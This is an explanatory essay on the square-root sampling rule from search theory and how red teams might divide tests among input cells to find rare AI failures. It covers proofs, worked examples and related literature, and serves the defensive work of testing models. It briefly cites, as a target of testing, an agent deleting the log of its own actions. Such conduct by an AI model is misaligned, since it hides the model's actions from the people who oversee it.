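# The square-root sampling rule and the search for rare failures in red-team testing

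## What problem does the square-root rule solve?

The square-root sampling rule comes from the mathematics of search. It applies to someone who is looking for a single hidden target, has a probability for each place it might be, and chooses at random where to look. On average, the searcher finds the target soonest by looking in each place in proportion to the square root of its probability. A place nine times as likely as another to hold the target should get three times as many looks. Researchers have applied the rule to protein folding and airport screening. It also bears on red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI model to find its faults before somebody else does.

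A red team acts as an adversary, or as a user who triggers a failure by accident. The team, which may consist of people or other AI models, sends inputs to the model under test and checks the outputs. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt. For an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, the input may be a scenario with files, instructions and a simulated office. The team looks for a particular behaviour, such as an agent deleting the log of its own actions or a chatbot giving a working recipe for a nerve agent.

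Common failures show up quickly, and developers train them away. The failures that remain tend to require an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a particular request in a particular language late in a long conversation. Rare failures can still do harm because a widely used model receives so many inputs. If a model fails on one input in a million and handles a hundred million a day, it fails about a hundred times a day. Testers who draw inputs from the same traffic would need a million tests on average to see one failure.

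The testers also can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. They have to choose where to test. A failure may stay hidden for a very long time if they put nearly all their tests where they expect trouble and it lies elsewhere, but spreading the tests evenly ignores what they knew at the start.

### A prize in one of N boxes

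To make the choice of inputs manageable, the team can divide the input space into *cells*, such as topics, task types or scenario templates. The space may contain a *failure region*, a set of inputs on which the model shows the behavior the testers are looking for. The square-root rule is about how to divide the tests among the cells.

Buck and Wiedemann (2021), in *A Simple Search Problem*, reduce the problem to finding a prize in one of N boxes. Opening a box takes one unit of work, and the searcher knows the probability that each box holds the prize. These probabilities form the *prior*, p. In *fixed sampling*, the searcher picks each box to open at random, using a fixed set of probabilities called the *test distribution*, q, and ignores which boxes have already been opened. The *mean search time* is the expected number of openings, up to and including the one that finds the prize.

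In red-team testing, the boxes are cells, opening a box is running a test, and the prize is the hidden failure. Opening the right box always reveals the prize, but a test in the right cell can miss the failure. A cell such as "questions about chemistry" contains countless prompts, and perhaps only a few of them trigger the failure. The person or program that grades the outputs may also miss it. The *hit probability*, s, is the chance that one test in a cell reveals the failure, given that the failure is in that cell, and it equals 1 for boxes.

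Suppose a coding assistant's work falls into ten task types. The team believes a hidden failure has a 0.64 probability of being in password handling and a 0.04 probability of being in each of the other nine types. Assume for now that a single test of the right type reveals the failure. *Even sampling*, which gives every type the same share of tests, then needs ten tests on average, wherever the failure is. *Proportional sampling*, which sets each type's share of tests, q, equal to its probability, p, needs about 1.6 tests on average to find a password failure but 25 to find a failure in any other type. Weighted by the team's probabilities, the average is exactly ten, so proportional sampling is no faster overall than even sampling, even though it uses what the team knows.

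The square-root rule sets the test distribution between these two:

q_i = √p_i / (√p_1 + √p_2 + … + √p_N)

The password cell is sixteen times as likely as any other cell, so it gets four times as many tests: 4 in 13, against 1 in 13 for each of the rest. A password failure now takes 3.25 tests on average to find and any other failure takes 13, so the mean search time falls to 6.76 tests. A short calculus proof shows that no other fixed test distribution has a lower mean. If the hit probability were one in a thousand in every cell, all the waiting times would grow a thousandfold, to a mean of 6,760 tests against 10,000, but the best shares would not change. If hit probabilities differ between cells, p/s replaces p under the square root.

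### What the rule assumes

The saving of about a third in this example depends on five assumptions, besides the simplification that every test costs the same.

1. There is one target, and it lies in one of the cells. Several targets make a different problem, and Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, counted multiple and false targets among the field's unsolved difficulties. A red team cannot even be sure that there is a failure to find. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, proposes a warning sign: the searcher can calculate the mean search time in advance, so a search that has run to more than about twice that length casts doubt on the prior or on the existence of the target. It is a weak sign. In the ten-cell example, with a correct prior and a failure present, the search still runs past twice its mean about 13 percent of the time.

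2. The searcher knows the prior. Scientific American's *Face Value*, an article on the airport version of the rule, called accurate probabilities of this sort "a tall order". Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, goes further and treats the prior as a subjective choice by the analyst, with no true distribution behind it for the analyst to get right. Hong has lost submarines in mind, where the same accident never happens twice under the same conditions. A red team is often in a similar position with a new model, for which it can draw on past incidents and expert opinion but has no record of how often failures of the kind have turned up in each cell.

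3. The prior stays put. The target does not move, and nothing happens during the search to make one cell likelier and another less likely, apart from the search's own lack of success. A developer who retrains the model halfway through the tests breaks this assumption.

4. The draws are independent. A searcher who remembers which boxes are empty would do better to open the likeliest box first, then the next likeliest, and never return to any of them. Zhou and Abagyan (1999), in *Efficient Stochastic Global Optimization for Protein Structure Prediction*, concede that forgetting looks odd in a simple guessing game, since with two options a wrong first guess gives away the answer. Their defence is that in a protein simulation the surroundings keep changing, so a value that failed earlier may succeed later. Snider's reason is that a searcher can look straight at the target and not recognise it.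 The second reason suits red teaming rather well, because one harmless answer about chemistry hardly clears the whole of chemistry.

5. The yardstick is the mean number of tests. This is not the usual one in search theory, where, according to Richardson, the aim is ordinarily the highest probability of detection for a limited amount of effort.

Three guessing games in Abagyan and Totrov (1999), *Ab Initio Folding of Peptides by the Optimal-Bias Monte Carlo Minimization Procedure*, show how much the last assumption matters. In all three, the player knows how often each value occurs, but the best way to guess depends on the goal. A player who has a single guess at one hidden value should always name the most common value. A player who must get many hidden values right at once should guess each value as often as it occurs, which is proportional sampling. The square-root rule is best only in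 the third game, where the player keeps guessing until the answer is right and wants to use as few guesses as possible on average. It is not obvious that a red team with a fixed budget of tests and a deadline has this third goal.

### A rule found several times

The systematic study of search began in the Second World War. Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group wanted to know how ships and aircraft with limited time should divide their effort over an area of sea. According to Richardson, many of the basic concepts were in place by the spring of 1942. Much of the work stayed secret for years. Koopman (1957) reworked some of it for open publication in *The Theory of Search*, and the same material also formed a chapter of a confidential Navy report. Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares in Spain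 in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, and the US Coast Guard adopted it to plan rescues.

The vocabulary of cells and priors comes from this tradition, but the square-root rule differs from Koopman's allocation, which maximises the chance of detection for a fixed amount of effort. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) explains that Koopman's allocation gives no effort to regions below a threshold. The square-root rule gives every cell with nonzero probability some share of the tests.

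The rule has no single discoverer. Buck and Wiedemann proved it in an internal publication in 1984, which became public only in May 2021, some months after Wiedemann's death. They wanted to estimate, without sorting an enormous list of boxes by probability, how long the best orderly search would take. They weren't recommending random search, but used the best random search to get a bound that was easy to compute.

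Some accounts credit the rule's next discovery to a software engineering conference paper, Shooman (1991), *A micro software reliability model for prediction and test apportionment*. This would be the reported origin closest to red teaming. However, the credit is second-hand, and the paper's title shows only that it dealt with dividing up tests, not that it arrived at a square root.

Abagyan and Totrov came to the rule from biology. A protein chain folds into a particular shape, and their task was to find the shape with the lowest energy. Their program describes a shape by the angles of rotation about the chemical bonds. The prior is how often each angle occurs in known protein structures. The program repeatedly redraws a group of angles at random, moves the molecule to the nearest energy minimum, and accepts or rejects the result. Drawing common angles more often made the search more than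 ten times as efficient as drawing all angles evenly.

That gain came from using the prior, and the exact form of the bias made no clear difference. Abagyan and Totrov found that the square-root bias performed about as well as an earlier version that used proportional sampling. Zhou and Abagyan also saw little difference between the two. They expected the square root to do better on less standard test molecules, because it samples rare angles more often, but they did not show this. These results differ from the boxes example, where proportional sampling gets no benefit from the prior. Unlike the guesses in that example, a folding program's steps are not independent, because it keeps most of the molecule unchanged from one step to the next and records the shapes it has visited too often.

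The best-known version concerns airports. William Press, a computational biologist, had been using the method to find particular snippets of DNA in very large genetic datasets. According to Blakeslee, in *Math Backs Limited Profiling in Airport Screening*, he realized while passing through an airport that the same calculation applied to choosing passengers for a second search. His 2009 paper, *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, compared several ways of choosing them and cited the two protein papers as forerunners. On this model, screeners who pick passengers in proportion to their prior probability of being a terrorist do no better than screeners who pick at random from everyone, because they keep searching the same innocent people. Under the square-root rule, a passenger 100 times as likely as the average to be a terrorist should face a second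 search 10 times as often.

In an abstract reproduced in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010), Press extends the argument beyond airports to any "bell-ringer" that a searcher must find by sampling with replacement and can recognise on sight, with certainty or with some probability. A rare failure in an AI model fits that description if the testers sample their tests with replacement.

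Snider's paper, which came a year after Press's, starts from eye movements. When someone scans a crowd for a face after a friend has pointed vaguely in its direction, the eye jumps quickly but recognition is slow, so the number of places checked matters more than the distance travelled. Snider works mainly with a continuous space instead of separate boxes. In that space, the best density of looks follows the square root of the prior density when the searcher has to come very close to the target to notice it. When a single look takes in a wide area, the best pattern can be quite different, and the target's most likely location may not be the best place to look.

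## Why is the square root the best fixed sampling distribution?

The rule follows from the number of independent random draws needed to succeed. Suppose the failure is in cell i and one test there is enough to reveal it. Each test then succeeds with probability q_i, independently of the others. The search ends on test k if the first k − 1 tests miss and test k hits, which has probability (1 − q_i)^(k−1) · q_i. This is the geometric distribution. *A Toolbox for Refined Information-Theoretic Analyses with Applications* (2024) also uses it for the number of random guesses needed to find a hidden value.

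The mean of this distribution, m, is 1/q_i. The tester spends one test and, if it misses, which happens with probability 1 − q_i, needs m more on average. So m = 1 + (1 − q_i)m, which gives m = 1/q_i. For example, a cell that gets one test in twenty takes twenty tests on average to hit.

The tester does not know which cell holds the failure, so the mean search time weights each cell's wait by its prior probability:

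T(q) = p_1/q_1 + p_2/q_2 + … + p_N/q_N

The problem is to find the shares q_i that add up to 1 and make T as small as possible. If a cell has some prior probability but gets no tests, T is infinite, because the search might never end. (If a test in the right cell hits only with probability s_i, then q_i·s_i replaces q_i in the sum.)

### Why proportional and even sampling tie

Under proportional sampling, q_i equals p_i, so every term of the sum is 1 and T is N. Under even sampling, q_i is 1/N, so each term is N·p_i, and the terms also add up to N because the probabilities add up to 1. Proportional and even sampling therefore tie for every prior, as they did in the coding-assistant example.

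Cohen and Shenker (2002), in *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found the same tie in file sharing. Computers in the networks they studied look for a file by asking other computers more or less at random. Users' requests correspond to the prior, and each file's share of storage corresponds to the test distribution. Existing networks kept copies roughly in proportion to demand, but on average this made searches no shorter than keeping the same number of copies of every file.

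Proportional and uniform sampling waste tests in different ways. Suppose ten likely cells have a probability of 9 percent each, for a total of 90 percent, and 1,000 unlikely cells have 0.01 percent each. Both methods need 1,010 tests on average. Under proportional sampling, finding a failure takes about 11 tests on average if it is in a likely cell and 10,000 if it is in an unlikely one. During those 10,000 tests, the tester draws each likely cell about 900 times and finds nothing. Only a tenth of searches are for failures in unlikely cells, but they contribute 1,000 of the 1,010 tests in the mean.

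Buck and Wiedemann give a formula for the expected number of repeated draws. In the 1,010-cell example, a proportional search misses 1,009 times on average, and 953 of those misses are in cells the tester has already drawn. Under even sampling, only half of the misses are repeats. The other half are spread over about 500 different cells, nearly all of which the tester had good reason to think were empty.

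### Finding the minimum

If the tester moves a small share of tests, ε, from cell j to cell i, the term for cell i falls by about ε·p_i/q_i² and the term for cell j rises by about ε·p_j/q_j². The move shortens the search if the fall is bigger than the rise. At the best test distribution no such move can help, so p_i/q_i² must have the same value in every cell. That makes q_i² proportional to p_i, and q_i proportional to √p_i. Buck and Wiedemann get the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard calculus method for minimising something under a constraint, in this case that the shares add up to 1.

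The ratio p_i/q_i² also shows what is wrong with the alternatives. It equals 1/p_i under proportional sampling, so an extra test helps most in the least likely cells. Under even sampling it equals N²·p_i, and an extra test helps most in the most likely cells.

There is also a proof without calculus. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, give it in a study of how to tell when a language model's answer is unreliable. It uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers a and b:

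(Σ a_i·b_i)² ≤ (Σ a_i²)·(Σ b_i²)

The two sides are equal only when the numbers in one list are a fixed multiple of those in the other. Let a_i be √(p_i/q_i) and b_i be √q_i. Their product is √p_i, so the inequality becomes

(Σ √p_i)² ≤ (Σ p_i/q_i)·(Σ q_i) = T(q)

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The left side does not depend on q, so no fixed test distribution can have a mean search time below (Σ√p_i)². Only the square-root rule reaches this minimum, since equality requires p_i/q_i to be proportional to q_i.

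Proportional and even sampling tie because the formula for mean search time is symmetric. If the tester makes q proportional to a power of the prior, p^a, the mean search time is (Σp_i^a)·(Σp_i^(1−a)), which stays the same when a and 1 − a are swapped. Even sampling is a = 0 and proportional sampling is a = 1, so they have the same mean search time. The square root, a = 1/2, is the midpoint between them.

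The exponent does not have to be exactly 1/2. Cohen and Shenker proved that a distribution beats both even and proportional sampling if it favours the likelier cell in every pair, but by a smaller ratio than the prior does. In the 1,010-cell example, the square root needs 169 tests on average, while the cube root (a = 1/3) and the two-thirds power both need 212.

The proof depends on independent draws. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (Kuśmierz, Bier and Gudowska-Nowak, 2016) compares the rule, which it calls the square-root principle, with the case of a searcher that wanders along a line, moving only to neighbouring points. The shortest mean search time in that case has a similar formula, but it uses the square root of the probability that the target lies beyond a given distance. A red team that makes small edits to its last prompt is more like this searcher than like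 someone drawing boxes at random.

### Two worked examples

Snider illustrates the rule with two sites, one with a 99 percent chance of holding the target and one with 1 percent. Proportional sampling needs 0.99/0.99 + 0.01/0.01 = 2 looks on average, the same as tossing a coin each time. Snider then moves one percentage point of the looks to the unlikely site, which lowers the average to 0.99/0.98 + 0.01/0.02, or about 1.5. (The printed sums have 0.1 for 0.01 and 0.2 for 0.02, but the totals are right.) The best split follows the square roots, 0.995 and 0.1, which gives the unlikely site about 9 percent of the looks and lowers the average to 1.20. Compared with proportional sampling, the average rises from 1.01 looks to 1.10 for a target at the likely site and falls from 100 to 11 for one at the unlikely site.

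In the 1,010-cell example, the square roots are 0.3 for each likely cell and 0.01 for each unlikely one. They add up to 3 + 10 = 13, and 13² is 169. The table compares four ways of spreading the tests.

| Test distribution | Share of tests in the ten likely cells | Mean wait if the failure is in a likely cell | Mean wait if it is in an unlikely cell | Mean search time | Chance of needing more than 5,000 tests |
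|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% | 11 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 6.1% |
| Square root | 23% | 43 | 1,300 | 169 | 0.21% |
| Cube root | 9% | 114 | 1,097 | 212 | 0.10% |
| Even | 1% | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0.71% |

The square-root rule gives each likely cell thirty times as many tests as each unlikely one. The likely cells together get only 23 percent of the tests, even though they hold 90 percent of the probability, because there are a hundred times as many unlikely cells.

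Although the square-root rule needs fewer tests on average, it takes 35 tests to complete half of all searches, whereas proportional sampling takes 9. A tester who can run only a few dozen tests might reasonably prefer proportional sampling.

How much the rule saves also depends on how uneven the prior is. According to Cohen and Shenker, it can at most halve the mean with two cells, but it can save far more with many. If the prior falls off as 1/i, so that the tenth most likely cell is a tenth as likely as the first, the rule reduces the mean by a factor of roughly a quarter of the natural logarithm of N, which is between three and four for a million cells. If the prior falls off as 1/i², the factor for a million cells is several thousand. Cohen and Shenker also took priors from real records of web traffic, and for large numbers of items the square root cut the mean to between 30 and 50 percent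 of what even or proportional copying needed. To get the largest savings, a red team would need a very uneven prior that it trusted.

### The minimum as an entropy

The minimum, (Σ√p_i)², is also a measure of how spread out the prior is. The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_i·ln p_i. If N cells are equally likely, H is ln N, so e^H can serve as an effective number of cells even when the probabilities differ. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced a whole family of such measures, one for each order α:

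H_α(p) = ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

Here α is any positive number except 1, and as α approaches 1 the formula approaches Shannon's. Every order gives ln N for N equally likely cells, but the values differ for uneven priors because a lower order gives more weight to unlikely cells. At order 1/2 the formula becomes 2·ln(Σ√p_i), and its exponential, (Σ√p_i)², equals the shortest mean search time. In *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020) credit this form of the result to Sundaresan.

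With the best fixed sampling, the 1,010-cell search takes as long on average as a search among 169 equally likely cells. Shannon entropy gives an effective number of only 22 cells. Buck and Wiedemann proved that the Shannon figure can never exceed the shortest mean search time, but it can be far lower, as it is here. A tester who used it to plan the work would underestimate the search time by a factor of almost eight.

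The entropy interpretation also helps when cells combine several features. If the tester thinks that a hidden failure's task type and language are independent, the entropies add, so the mean search times multiply, and the tester can draw the task type and the language separately, each by the square-root rule. In the coding-assistant example, the shortest mean search time is 6.76 tests for the ten task types. For two languages with probabilities of 99 percent and 1 percent, it is 1.20 tests. The twenty combined cells therefore need 8.1 tests on average, compared with 20 for even or proportional sampling. Independence is a strong assumption for a red team, however, since a rare failure may occur only for a particular task in a particular language.

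Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use the same quantity to distinguish a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. For each token the model is about to produce, they calculate the smallest average number of random draws needed to hit that token, then add up the logarithms over the whole answer. Among the signals that required no extra computation, this sum distinguished right from wrong answers best in 10 of 13 settings.

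### If very long searches are the main worry

In the mean, one search of 10,000 tests counts the same as ten searches of 1,000. A tester who considers the single long search worse can instead minimise a higher *moment*, the average of a power of the search time, which gives long searches extra weight. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Huleihel and others on *factorial moments*, a variant that makes the algebra exact. If G is the number of tests a search takes, the factorial moment of order 2 is the average of G(G + 1)/2, and the factorial moment of order ρ is the average of G(G + 1)…(G + ρ − 1)/ρ!.

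For a failure in cell i this average is exactly 1/q_i^ρ, so the tester has to minimise Σ p_i/q_i^ρ. Moving small shares of tests between cells, as before, shows that p_i/q_i^(ρ+1) must now be the same everywhere. The solution is

q_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+ρ))

Order 1 is the ordinary mean and gives the square root. Order 2 gives the cube root, and order 3 gives the fourth root. As the order ρ grows, the test distribution flattens toward even sampling, which minimizes the longest mean wait for any cell.

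Lower values of ρ make the distribution steeper. As ρ approaches 0, the best choice becomes proportional sampling, which minimises the average logarithm of the cells' mean waits. At ρ = −1, the best choice is to put every test in the most likely cell. In Abagyan and Totrov's three guessing games, making a single guess corresponds to ρ = −1, having to guess many values correctly at once corresponds to 0, and guessing repeatedly until success corresponds to 1.

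No single distribution is best for every ρ, a point *Why Botnets Work* (2018) makes about networks of hijacked computers that guess a password without coordinating. The tester therefore has to decide how much worse a long search is than a short one. In the 1,010-cell example, moving from the square root to the cube root raises the mean from 169 tests to 212 but halves the chance of needing more than 5,000. Proportional sampling has the same mean as even sampling but does badly when long searches are given more weight, since its factorial moment of order 2 is about ten times as large.

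A search for a failure that does not exist ends only when the tester gives up. File-sharing networks have the same problem with requests for files that nobody has. The reasonable stopping point depends on the cell that gets the fewest tests. In the 1,010-cell example, the tester needs about 30,000 tests under proportional sampling, 3,900 under the square-root rule and 3,000 under even sampling to have a 95 percent chance of hitting a failure in any given unlikely cell.

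Cohen and Shenker's remedy is to set a minimum share of tests for every cell. Any cell that would fall below the minimum gets the minimum, and the others divide the remaining tests in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. They proved that this gives the shortest mean search time that the minimum allows. To keep every cell's mean wait to at most 1,100 tests, the tester gives each unlikely cell one test in 1,100 and divides the remaining eleventh of the tests among the ten likely cells. This raises the mean search time from 169 to 209 tests. A tester who fears long searches should therefore move from square-root sampling towards even sampling.

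## What changes if the tester remembers earlier tests?

The square-root rule is the best choice only for a tester who doesn't remember earlier tests. Keeping a record lets the tester do better, and the gain depends on how conclusive a single test is.

With boxes, where one look settles everything, the best plan is to work down from the likeliest, as Buck and Wiedemann show. If a less likely box came directly before a likelier one, swapping the two would bring the likelier one forward by one look and push the other back by one, which lowers the average. With the cells numbered from the likeliest down, the mean search time of this ordered search is

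1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + … + N·p_N

In the 1,010-cell example, ordered search takes an average of 5.5 looks if the failure is in one of the ten likely cells and 510.5 if it is in one of the thousand unlikely ones. The overall average is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 510.5 = 56 looks, compared with 169 for the square-root rule. Ordered search has a 90 percent chance of finding the failure within ten looks, compared with 19 percent for the square-root rule, and never takes more than 1,010 looks.

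### How much forgetting can cost

Buck and Wiedemann put limits on the gap in both directions. Both proofs are short.

For the lower limit on ordered search, imagine a forgetful searcher who draws the i-th likeliest cell with probability proportional to 1/i. To make the shares add up to 1, each has to be divided by the harmonic number H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The mean wait for cell i is then i·H_N, so this searcher's mean search time is exactly H_N times that of ordered search. The square-root rule is at least as fast as any other fixed sampling, which gives

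mean of ordered search ≥ (Σ√p_i)² / H_N

The harmonic number grows about as slowly as the natural logarithm of N. It is 7.5 for 1,010 cells and 14.4 for a million, so even with a million cells, forgetting earlier tests cannot make the mean search more than 14.4 times as long. The worst case is a prior that falls off as 1/i², because its square roots fall off as 1/i and the imaginary searcher then follows the square-root rule.

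The upper limit comes from counting how many different cells the square-root searcher opens. Suppose the failure is in cell i. The searcher opens some other cell j at least once before reaching it with probability q_j/(q_i + q_j), since only the draws of i and j matter. Under the square-root rule, and weighted by the prior, this is

p_i·√p_j / (√p_i + √p_j)

Add the same expression with i and j exchanged, and the sum simplifies to √p_i·√p_j. Over all pairs of cells these products add up to ((Σ√p_i)² − 1)/2. Counting the cell that holds the failure as well, the searcher opens ((Σ√p_i)² + 1)/2 different cells on average, and the remaining draws, nearly half of the total, are repeats. A searcher who drew by the same rule but skipped the repeats would need only that many looks. Ordered search is the best search with memory, so

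mean of ordered search ≤ ((Σ√p_i)² + 1) / 2

In the 1,010-cell example, 84 of the 169 draws are repeats. Skipping them leaves 85 draws, and checking the most likely cells first saves another 29. An even prior reaches the upper limit exactly, because when all cells are equally likely, their order doesn't matter and the only saving comes from avoiding repeats.

Press worked out where common priors fall between these limits by dividing the mean search time of the square-root rule by that of ordered search. If the prior falls off as 1/i^b, with b less than 2, this ratio is about 4/(2 − b) when there are many cells. The ratio peaks near b = 2 and then falls, because a very steep prior puts nearly all the probability in the first few cells and both searches end quickly.

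| Prior | Square-root mean divided by ordered mean |
|---|---|
| Even | 2 |
| Falls off as 1/i | 4 |
| Falls off as 1/i², a million cells | 14.4 |
| Falls off as 1/i³ | 4.1 |
| Falls off exponentially with rank | 4 |
| Bell-shaped in 20 dimensions | 11 |

Press considered the last kind of result surprisingly modest, given how much volume a high-dimensional space has. For a bell-shaped prior, the ratio grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions.

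Buck and Wiedemann had found the same pattern for cells that combine several independent features. Suppose a test scenario has ten two-way settings, and for each one the tester assigns a 90 percent probability to one value and 10 percent to the other. Of the 1,024 combinations, ordered search tries 20 on average and the square-root rule 110. With twenty settings there are about a million combinations, and the means rise to roughly 1,620 and 12,100. Both searches take about a hundred times as long, but the ratio between them rises only from 5.5 to 7.5. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of combinations, and remembering earlier tests does little to offset it.

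### When a test can miss

All of this assumes that a single test of a cell will find any failure there. If a test can miss a failure, the tester has to retest cells where earlier tests found nothing.

After n tests in the right cell, the chance of having found the failure is 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−sn) when the hit probability, s, is small. Search theorists call this an *exponential detection function*. Koopman derived the same curve for an aircraft flying at random over a patch of sea, and *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) gives the reasoning. Each new stretch of track covers a certain share of the patch, but it helps only if the earlier track missed the target, so returns diminish. A random track long enough to cover the patch once has a 63 percent chance of finding the target.

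Evenly spaced parallel sweeps would be certain to find the target, but navigators make errors that leave gaps and overlaps. According to Braga, the random formula is already the right one for an aircraft whose typical position error is half its sweep width. A tester who tries to cover a topic systematically has a similar problem, since two prompts with different wording may amount to the same test.

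With this detection function, the best search with memory always puts the next bit of effort where it is most likely to succeed. It is convenient to count effort in units of 1/s tests, so that z units in the right cell find the failure with probability 1 − e^(−z). If cell i has already received z_i units, a little more effort there succeeds at the rate

p_i · e^(−z_i)

This is the prior probability times the marginal detection, the extra chance of a hit if the failure is there. The tester starts in the likeliest cell and stays until its rate has dropped to that of the next likeliest, then works on both, and so on. All the cells in use therefore have the same rate, λ, which falls as the search goes on. Setting p_i·e^(−z_i) equal to λ gives the effort spent so far:

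z_i = ln p_i − ln λ, if p_i is greater than λ, and otherwise zero

Cumulative effort therefore follows the logarithm of the prior. Koopman solved the problem for the exponential case. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended the solution to other detection functions, and *A Problem of Optimum Distribution of Search Effort* (Arkin, 1964) gave explicit formulas for the best search and its mean duration when the cells can be numbered. The general theorem usually cited today is in a 1975 book by the search theorist Lawrence Stone.

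Braga considers an aircraft with two hours to search four equal patches of sea, where the probabilities of finding the target are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The aircraft should spend the first 17 minutes in the most likely patch, the next 49 minutes in the two most likely, and the remaining 54 minutes in the three most likely, never visiting the fourth. This plan has a 45.5 percent chance of finding the target. An even split gives 39.4 percent, staying in the most likely patch gives 34.6, and the best of the six allocations Braga first tried by guesswork gives 45.0. Square-root shares would give 42.2.

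If bad weather ended this search early, the crew would still have had the best possible chance of success for the time they had flown, and if they got an extra hour, they could carry on with the same plan. A plan with this property is *uniformly optimal*. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, gives two reasons for wanting such a plan: it protects against budget cuts, and it makes an early find likelier, which saves money. It also has the shortest mean search time, because the mean is the area under the curve that plots the chance the search is still running against time, and the plan keeps that curve as low as possible at every moment. These chances are calculated from the prior and may differ from the true ones, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) emphasises.

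The theorem requires diminishing returns from the first attempt onward. If a complicated agent scenario takes fifty attempts to set up properly, the first attempts have almost no chance of success, and a tester who looks only one step ahead may never start on it.

### Why missed detections narrow the gap

Hong gives the plan for two cells with a detection rate of 1. If one cell holds 90 percent of the probability and the other 10 percent, the tester puts all effort into the likelier cell for the first ln 9, or about 2.2, units. By then, the chance that the failure is in that cell and still undetected has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, the same as for the other cell, so the tester splits the remaining effort evenly.

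The area under the curve is 1.02 for the opening stage and 0.40 for the rest, so the mean search time is 1.42 units. The square-root rule, which splits the effort three to one throughout, takes 1.6 units on average, and proportional sampling, which splits it nine to one, takes 2. If a test in the right cell hits one time in a thousand, these means are 1,420, 1,600 and 2,000 tests. Memory therefore cuts the square-root rule's search time by 11 percent. If looks never missed, it would cut it by 31 percent, because ordered search would take 1.1 looks on average and the square-root rule would still take 1.6.

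The same pattern holds in the 1,010-cell example. A likely cell is 900 times as likely as an unlikely one, and ln 900 is 6.8. The tester therefore puts 6.8 units of testing into each of the ten likely cells, 68 in all, before testing anywhere else, and then divides further testing equally among all 1,010 cells. The search takes about 118 units on average, compared with 169 under the square-root rule.

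| Hit probability per test | Best search with memory (mean tests) | Square-root rule (mean tests) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 169 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 177 | 338 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,120 | 1,690 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 117,700 | 169,000 | 1.4 |

Press calculated such ratios for 1,000 cells, with hit probabilities from 95 percent down to 5 percent, and found that they moved closer to 1 as the hit probability fell. This happens because even the best plan must test the same cells repeatedly when hits are unlikely. With ten equally likely cells and a hit probability of one in a thousand, drawing cells at random takes 10,000 tests on average. Visiting them in strict rotation takes 9,995.5, so keeping perfect records saves an average of 4.5 tests.

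With an uneven prior, memory retains some value because it lets the tester change the shares during the search. The uniformly optimal plan starts with every test in the likeliest cells, a steeper distribution than proportional sampling, and ends with tests spread evenly. Each empty test makes the failure less likely to be in the cell just tested, and Hong proved for the exponential case that, under this plan, the remaining probability is equal across all the cells searched so far. The square-root tester ignores this and gives each likely cell thirty times as many tests as each unlikely one throughout the search. These fixed shares are a compromise between the steep distribution that suits the start and the even one that suits the end.

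### When fixed sampling is still reasonable

A tester needs only a count of the tests run in each cell to follow the uniformly optimal plan. A single red team with a thousand cells can easily keep these counts in a log, so it needs a better reason than saving memory to use the square-root rule.

The team may not know the hit probability. If it is the same in every cell, the square-root shares do not depend on it, but the uniformly optimal plan uses it to decide when to leave the likely cells. Suppose the hit probability in the 1,010-cell example is one in 1,000 but the tester believes it is one in 100. The tester leaves the likely cells after about 680 tests in each, when half of the failures there would still be undetected, and then spreads the effort over all the cells. The search takes nearly 570,000 tests on average, over three times the square-root rule's 169,000. A tester who assumes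 one in 10,000 stays too long in the likely cells and needs about 178,000, slightly more than the square-root rule. A tenfold error in the hit probability can therefore add more tests than the plan with memory saves. An error that large is plausible, since a red team is looking for a failure it has never seen.

Sometimes many testers search without coordinating. If they could coordinate, k testers would divide the ordered list among themselves and finish about k times as fast. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, point out that this arrangement is fragile. If one searcher drops out, nobody opens that searcher's boxes. Small differences between the lists can leave as many boxes unopened. Suppose one searcher takes the odd-numbered boxes and another takes the even-numbered ones, but the second searcher's list has one extra box near the top.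 Every later box moves down a place on that list, so from there on both searchers open the odd-numbered boxes and neither opens the even-numbered ones. Two contractors working from different versions of a list of scenario templates could make the same mistake.

Searchers who act independently avoid this problem. If up to f of them may drop out, they can follow the plan for k − f searchers with no further loss. But they are slower than coordinated searchers. For an ordered list with no known prior, Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that two uncoordinated searchers can be at most 9/8 times as fast as one, three can be at most 4/3 times as fast, and a large number k can be at most about k/4 times as fast.

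Searchers lose less time by not coordinating if they know the prior. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, found that a large group without coordination takes about twice as long as a coordinated one if the prior is even, and about 2 + b times as long if it falls off as 1/i^b with b between 0 and 1. In their best plan, the searchers remember their own looks and change their shares over time. With two searchers and three boxes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, each searcher's first look goes to the first box with probability 60 percent, to the second with 40 percent, and never to the third. The square-root rule would instead give shares of 42, 34 and 24 percent. As the search continues, the plan adds less likely boxes and gives every box already included an equal chance, much as the uniformly optimal plan does for a single searcher.

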